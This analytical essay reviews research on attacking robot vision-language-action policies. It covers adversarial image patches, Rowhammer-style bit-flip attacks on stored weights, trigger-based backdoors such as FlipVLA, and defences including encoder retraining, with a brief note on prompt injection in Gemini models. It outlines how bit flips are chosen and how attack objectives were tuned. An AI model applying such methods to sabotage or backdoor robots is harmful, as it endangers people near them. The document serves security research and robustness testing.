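Policy attacks may matter more in future because companies are handing more of a robot's control to learned models. Parada reports that Google's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table, while Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole body. An error that once sent a hand to the wrong place could now also send the robot walking in the wrong direction. *LEASH* (2026) describes a similar shift towards general-purpose models, with GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all supporting ready-made robot control. It argues that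 unsafe behaviour can therefore reach users quickly, but acknowledges that these robots are still slow, expensive to run and not very dexterous.

Giving a learned policy more control over a robot doesn't have to weaken the robot's protection. *LEASH* proposes a safety layer that works with almost any model, and a maker can keep a conventional force limit under a policy that controls the entire body. The force limit would matter more as the policy took on more of the movement, but a patch wouldn't fool it any more easily.

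Giving the safety functions themselves to learned models is the greater danger. Google's planner already detects people through the camera and can stop a robot, which makes it a useful addition to a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper. If a company removed those sensors because the planner seemed good enough, one misleading image might both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the stop.

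## Do attacks on weak policies say anything about capable ones?

OpenVLA can lose more than a quarter of its successes when a square of random noise appears in its camera's view. A sceptic could reasonably say that making such a policy fail with an adversarial patch proves little. Developers will eventually build policies that cope with ordinary clutter, and the published attacks may then no longer matter.

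The objection is partly right, because some results depend on the design of one early policy and others overstate how much the attacker contributed. But even after researchers removed nearly all of OpenVLA's sensitivity to random noise, adversarial patches made it fail in most runs.

### What random noise costs each policy

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) attacked three policies by scrambling the output of their vision encoders, and used random patches as a control. The table compares this control with those of three other groups. All the patches covered about 5% of the image, and the success rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

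| Policy | Study | No patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Share of successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Wang and colleagues | 76.5 | 71.7 | 6 |
| OpenVLA | Fu and colleagues | 74.5 | 68.2 | 8 |
| OpenVLA | Xu and colleagues | 74.7 | 53.3 | 29 |
| OpenVLA | Pang and colleagues | 68.8 | 49.0 | 29 |
| UniVLA | Fu and colleagues | 95.0 | 93.2 | 2 |
| UniVLA | Pang and colleagues | 93.1 | 67.6 | 27 |
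| OpenVLA-OFT | Xu and colleagues | 97.2 | 85.7 | 12 |
| π0 | Xu and colleagues | 85.4 | 80.6 | 6 |
| π0.5 | Pang and colleagues | 96.6 | 94.6 | 2 |

The studies disagree about OpenVLA, probably because they placed the patch differently. Wang and colleagues kept it away from the objects and the robot. Pang and colleagues chose a random location for each run. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patch may sometimes hide an important object. Fu and colleagues used the same patch size as Wang and colleagues, and their small loss suggests they may have used the same placement too.

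A rough calculation shows how often random placement gets in the way. The patch is 50 pixels wide and the picture 224, so the patch has 175 possible positions along each side. Suppose the bowl is 20 pixels wide and near the middle. It then overlaps with the patch in 69 of those positions in each direction, so

chance of touching the bowl = (69 / 175)² ≈ 16%

If the plate and the gripper are about the same size, the patch touches at least one of the three in up to 47% of runs. With that much obstruction, losing 29% of successes is not surprising.

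Placement may not fully explain the disagreement about UniVLA. Its loss in percentage points was 14 times as large in Pang and colleagues' study as in Fu and colleagues', while OpenVLA's was only three times as large. Pang and colleagues attacked a single copy of UniVLA trained on all four suites, while Fu and colleagues attacked four copies, each trained on one suite. A copy trained on only ten tasks may need less of the scene to choose the right actions. Attacking both kinds of copy with the same placement would show whether this difference in training matters.

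π0.5 lost only two points even with random placement, but this doesn't have to mean that it understands a cluttered scene better. It has a second camera on the wrist, and Pang and colleagues placed a separate patch at an independent location in each camera's picture. If each patch had a 16% chance of touching the bowl, both would do so in only about 2.4% of runs. OpenVLA and UniVLA had one camera each, so they had no second view to fall back on.

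A robot's sensitivity to obstruction therefore depends on its cameras as well as its policy. The humanoid in *CLIFT* has both cameras in its head, so in this respect it may be more like OpenVLA than π0.5, however good its policy is.

### Making OpenVLA less sensitive

Xu and colleagues also tried to make OpenVLA more robust by retraining its vision encoder and leaving the rest of the model alone. Let E₀ be the original encoder, E the retrained one, x a clean picture and x′ the same picture with a patch. The retraining minimises

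½ · |E(x) − E₀(x)|² + ½ · |E(x′) − E₀(x)|²

The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean pictures close to the original. The second moves the output for a patched picture towards the output for the clean version. The researchers generated the patches with their own attack and regularly restarted it from noise so that the encoder wouldn't adapt to a single pattern.

The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four suites.

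| Patch | Original encoder (%) | Retrained encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| Xu and colleagues' own attack | 100 | 65.8 |

After retraining, random noise had almost no effect, but all three attacks still made the policy fail in most runs. UADA's patch-specific effect was about 51 points before and after retraining. Retraining reduced failures by about 20 points with random noise and about 19 with UADA, so it seems to have fixed the obstruction but left the rest of the attack intact.

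That slightly overstates UADA's resilience, because its effect before the retraining was already close to the maximum of 53 points. UADA eliminated 95% of the successes OpenVLA had with a random patch before the retraining, and 70% after it. The retraining helped, but most of the vulnerability had little to do with OpenVLA's sensitivity to clutter. An attacker who computed new patches on the retrained encoder might do even more damage.

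π0 is another policy that copes well with noise but not with attacks. It lost about five points to random patches in Xu and colleagues' study, and another 27 when they computed patches on its own encoder.

A high success rate doesn't ensure robustness. In Pang and colleagues' tests, UniVLA succeeded in 93% of runs without a patch, but it lost about the same share of its successes to noise as OpenVLA did. Without a patch, OpenVLA-OFT clearly outperformed π0 in Xu and colleagues' tests, but under their attack it failed in 65% of runs, compared with 46% for π0.

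Xu and colleagues suggest that the variety of camera views in the training data explains this difference. OpenVLA's encoder had learned mainly from fixed-camera images that all showed the arm, and OpenVLA-OFT started from that encoder. π0 had trained with wrist cameras from the beginning. If they are right, a company could improve its policy on ordinary tasks without making it much harder to attack.

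### How far do open policies trail closed ones?

The objection depends on closed policies being much more capable than the open ones researchers attack. The open ones are less capable than their LIBERO scores suggest. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a copy of π0 tuned for LIBERO succeeded in 92% of runs. On NVIDIA's leaderboard for its simulated benchmark RoboLab, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 runs in one category and 1 of 220 in another. The tasks differ, and tuning on a benchmark's own tasks is a large advantage, but the contrast shows that a high LIBERO score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

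*RoboDojo* (2026) tested 30 policies in simulation. At least one of them, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, scored similarly low, averaging about 4% over five kinds of task. *RoboDojo* also has a leaderboard for real robots. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a test in which a real arm moves items between containers. The organisers tuned policies from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA on data from that task, and concluded that none of the policies they tested was close to ready for production.

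None of these results measures the gap between open and closed policies, because none includes scores for a closed commercial model. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reviews three leaderboards but names no such model, so it doesn't measure the gap either. One of the three is *RoboArena* (2025), in which volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robot arms. The review found that no policy was clearly the best on all three, and that π0.5 was still near the top of some rankings despite its age.

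Robocurve's RoboHarm ran an open policy alongside two closed models, but the company chose the tasks to see whether models would refuse, so the test is a poor measure of the gap between open and closed models.

Google has published some evidence that its own closed policies were also weak in unfamiliar conditions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested several of them with changed backgrounds, distracting objects, and objects they hadn't been trained to handle. All of them had low success rates at handling the new objects. The researchers also used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour, and reproduced some of what they found on real robots. These policies predate Gemini Robotics 2, so the newest ones may do better.

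Capable closed policies are still partly hypothetical. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, finds that no approach is yet reliable enough for widespread commercial use on the harder manipulation tasks. Robots already do simpler tasks commercially, such as picking items in warehouses, and purpose-built systems handle these well. Parada writes that most robots still follow a fixed program or a remote operator's commands. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about robots five years from now than against claims about robots in use today.

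### Attacks that depend on one design

A change of design can defeat some attacks, such as UADA. Computing a UADA patch requires a model that outputs movement codes as OpenVLA does, so Fu and colleagues could not compute one on UniVLA. Someone can still paste a patch built on OpenVLA into UniVLA's input image, but can't use the same procedure on UniVLA to build a better one.

An attacker can apply UADA's idea of aiming for wrong movements to any policy if she finds another way to calculate how a change in the picture affects the movements. Tae and Lee did this for π0 by targeting its first refinement step. If a developer stops using movement codes, existing UADA software won't work on the new model, but this only delays an attacker who has the weights.

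Other findings also hold for a new design, but more weakly. Xu and colleagues computed patches on the base version of each model, then tested them on versions tuned for LIBERO. The patch-specific effect was about 28 points for OpenVLA and between four and five for π0, compared with about 53 and 27 points for patches computed directly on the tuned versions. OpenVLA's patches therefore kept roughly half their effect after further training, and π0's kept about a sixth.

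This is somewhat good news for a company that fine-tunes π0 for its own robots, since an attack developed on only the public version would lose most of its strength. But the result comes from one method, and a method designed for π0's action head might keep more of its effect.

### Three altered bits or three hundred

The clearest example of a weakness that changes in degree comes from attacks on a model's stored weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that store each weight as an eight-bit whole number, from −128 to 127, so that the policies fit on a robot's own computer. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring cells change. Changing the first bit of 5, for example, turns it into −123.

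The attacker needs to know the weights and run a program that shares the robot's memory. She first calculates how strongly each weight affects the robot's movement, then estimates the effect of each possible flip:

effect of a flip ≈ (change in movement per unit of weight) × (change in the weight)

The attacker flips the bits with the largest estimated effects. Gao and colleagues flipped them in software and didn't carry out Rowhammer on a robot's memory chips.

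On LIBERO, between one and five flips reduced OpenVLA's success to zero, depending on the suite. OpenVLA-OFT needed one. On the Spatial suite, π0 needed about 100 flips and π0.5 300. Random flips did little harm in the same tests, and π0.5 succeeded in 29 of 30 runs with 300 of them.

Overall competence doesn't explain this difference. Without any flips, OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of runs on the Spatial suite and π0 in 70%, yet π0 needed over 30 times as many flips. The action head is a more likely explanation, because π0 and π0.5 both use flow matching. When the researchers slightly changed these policies' starting noise, the final movement changed only 4% to 38% as much. Refinement therefore shrinks some disturbances, but Gao and colleagues caution that this measurement doesn't predict how many flips a policy can withstand.

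The number of bit flips needed may decide whether the attack is practical. An earlier Rowhammer attack on graphics memory produced eight flips, so one to five seems conceivable if the attacker can reach the right bits. Gao and colleagues don't claim that anyone could produce 100 to 300. A security team that read only the OpenVLA results would overestimate the risk to a robot running π0.5, even though both models have the weakness.

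The number of flips also depends on how well the attack suits the policy. An obvious aim is to maximise the squared distance between the altered movement a and the original movement a₀:

distance² = (a − a₀)², with slope 2(a − a₀)

The first attack tried to move the robot's action a away from its original value a₀. The two are equal at the start, so the slope is zero and gives the attacker no information about which bits to flip. π0 still succeeded in 76.7% of runs after 1,000 flips. An attack that made π0's movements larger in any direction needed about 1,000 flips to reduce success to zero, and one that pushed them all in a fixed direction needed about 100. If the researchers had stopped after the first attack, they could have reported that π0 was immune.

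They also tested 100 chosen bit flips on a real arm running π0.5, again by changing the weights in software. The arm put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 trials with the original weights, in 16 with 100 random flips and in none with the chosen ones. The random flips were spread across the whole model, while 99 of the chosen ones were in the layer that produces the final movement. The control shows that the number of flips wasn't the cause, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from choosing particular bits in that layer.

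A defence that worked on OpenVLA failed on π0. Protecting one early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, kept OpenVLA's success rate at 60% after 100 bit flips. On π0, protecting 14% of the weights in the part that generates movements didn't stop the attack, because the search found other weights to change. A developer who had tested the defence only on OpenVLA might have installed it on a robot that it didn't protect.

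### A failed attack that later worked

Gao and colleagues also tried to make OpenVLA fail only when a certain pattern was in view, but they couldn't do so without ruining its performance in ordinary scenes. Three months later, *FlipVLA* (2026) reported success with a different method on OpenVLA-OFT. After the chosen flips, the policy succeeded in about 98% of ordinary runs on the Spatial suite, but in only about 10% of runs with the trigger present.

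The policies differ, so the new method may not be the only reason for the improvement. But the sequence gives reason not to treat a failed attack on one open policy as evidence that a capable closed policy is safe.

The two studies also disagree about random flips, which reduced success to zero in *FlipVLA*. How the weights are stored could explain this. Gao and colleagues found that ten or more random flips could make OpenVLA-OFT's output meaningless when the weights were in a 16-bit format, because a single flip can make a 16-bit weight enormous. A flip in an eight-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps. A much larger number of flips could also explain the disagreement.

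### Weaknesses that come with ability

Conversely, a policy can be too limited to have the weakness. A model that can't read won't obey a printed order, so a researcher who tested it with printed notes would find nothing wrong. As policies learn to read labels, printed orders like those in Samarakoon and colleagues' tests could start to work on them.

Similarly, adding refusals makes a robot safer against direct harmful requests, but researchers can't test that safeguard on a policy such as OpenVLA, which has no way to refuse.

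Researchers could look for the point at which these weaknesses first appear. They could place the same printed notes in front of OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and each later open policy, with scrambled letters of the same size as a control. If the notes began to change the robot's choice of object in one generation, developers of closed policies with similar abilities would have a reason to run the test themselves. Finding no effect on OpenVLA would be useful only as a baseline for the later policies.

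### Does scale bring robustness?

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to fool. Google compared Gemini 1.5 with the more capable Gemini 2.0 under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its task, such as an email. The newer model was more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the comparison still shows that a more capable model is not automatically safer.

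Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied the question more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using models that spanned three orders of magnitude in size. Size alone didn't consistently make models more robust, but larger models gained more from training against attacks, and that training also protected them better against attacks it hadn't included. Attackers also did better when they used more compute, and their advantage grew as both sides used more.

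If VLAs behave the same way, developers shouldn't expect attacks to disappear as policies grow, but they could expect defensive training like Xu and colleagues' to work better on larger ones. That is a guess, because a robot policy outputs movements, and small movement errors can build up over a run, which has no close equivalent in a single written answer.

The existing results on VLAs can't settle the question. OpenVLA has about twice as many parameters as π0 and was more fragile to both random patches and chosen bit flips, so size isn't the only factor. But the two policies also differ in their cameras, training data, ancestor models and action heads. A proper test would train the same design on the same data at several sizes, compute a new attack on each, and include random patches. CronusVLA's two versions are fairly close to this, but their language models come from different families.

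π0 and π0.5 have very similar designs, so comparing them is the closest thing to a test of successive generations. After 100 chosen flips on the Spatial suite, π0 succeeded in none of its runs and π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 30. The newer policy was harder to break this way, but Tae and Lee's patches still made both policies fail almost every time.

### What weak policies are good for

Researchers can learn most from weak policies by repeating the same tests on each new generation. Random patches lowered scores by 21 points for OpenVLA, 12 for OpenVLA-OFT and 5 for π0 in Xu and colleagues' study, and by only 2 for π0.5 in Pang and colleagues' study. Patches computed with direct access seriously impaired all four. If this pattern holds, the next generation will cope better with ordinary obstruction but still fail under attacks computed with direct access.

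Researchers can also make mistakes on open policies with few consequences. Gao and colleagues found in simulation that their first attack objective gave the search no useful signal on π0, and that their defence didn't transfer from OpenVLA. On a closed commercial robot, the first problem would have looked like good security. An outside tester without the weights might never have discovered why the attack failed, because she would have had no gradient to inspect.

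Because the weights of π0 and π0.5 are public, DRIFT and the bit-flip study could also test versions of Pang and colleagues' smoothing explanation. The two studies supported only a weaker version of it. That version is more useful to developers of closed flow-matching policies than any particular patch's success rate, because they can test it on their own models.

Google's researchers tested their video simulator as a substitute for real robots by comparing its predictions with real-world results. They found a strong correlation, especially for changed backgrounds and distracting objects. The comparison was less informative for unfamiliar objects because all the policies did badly. A company with a closed policy could check open ones in the same way, by running several attacks on both and seeing whether the attacks rank in the same order. The attacks would need to vary in strength, since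 results from a set that always succeeds on OpenVLA wouldn't show which ones would work on a better policy.
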